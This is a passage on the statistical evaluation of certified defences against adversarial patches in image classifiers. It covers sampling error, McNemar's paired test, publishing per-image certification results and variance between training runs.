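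A test set is a sample of all the images that the defence might meet. If the true certified accuracy is p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy. With p = 60%, it works out as follows.

| Test images | Standard error (points) | Range that holds 95% of results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 59.6–60.4 |
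| 2,000 | 1.1 | 57.9–62.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 55.7–64.3 |

When two defences are tested on separate sets of the same size, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 1.4 times that of either accuracy alone. With 2,000 images in each set, it is about 1.5 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Testing both defences on the same images shows much more clearly which is better. A paired test counts only the images that one defence certifies and the other doesn't, because the rest don't help distinguish them. Suppose defence A certifies 1,200 of 2,000 images and defence B certifies 1,240, with 40 certified by A alone and 80 by B alone. If the defences were equally good, those 120 images should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 80 to 40 would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 tries.

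The standard error of the difference is now about 0.5 points, a third of its value with separate test sets. This procedure is called McNemar's test. It works best when the defences fail on mostly the same images, which small-norm results suggest is common. Mao and colleagues compared networks from six training methods on 10,000 handwritten digits. At the larger of two attack strengths, 452 images got no certificate from any of the six. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images. Patch defences probably share many failures too, since small or ambiguous objects are difficult for all of them.

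A paired test requires the result for each image, which overall scores don't provide. Two defences that certify 60% and 62% of images might disagree on as few as 2% of them or as many as 78%. Authors would need to publish which images each network certified, which takes one bit per image, or about six kilobytes for 50,000 images.

### Repeated training runs

A paired test can show that one trained network is better than another, but not that its training recipe is better. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images and the positions of the masks, so a second run might reverse a small lead.

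The reruns by Saha and colleagues help estimate the size of this effect. Their ResNet scored about a point higher than the PatchCleanser original at all three ImageNet patch sizes, and their transformer scored about a point lower. The three patch sizes aren't independent repeats, because each defence uses the same trained network for all of them. If chance alone explains these gaps, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.7 points, more than three times the sampling error on the full test set. Other differences between the groups' training could also have contributed, so this estimate is crude.

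With that much variation, testing on more images would do little to show whether a one-point difference between recipes is real. Researchers would need about four runs of each recipe for such a difference to be twice its standard error. Greedy Cutout's gains of four to six points on ImageNet are large enough to be convincing with fewer runs. On SVHN, two groups' results for the same recipe differed by almost ten points, so even a gain of several points needs repeated runs to be convincing.
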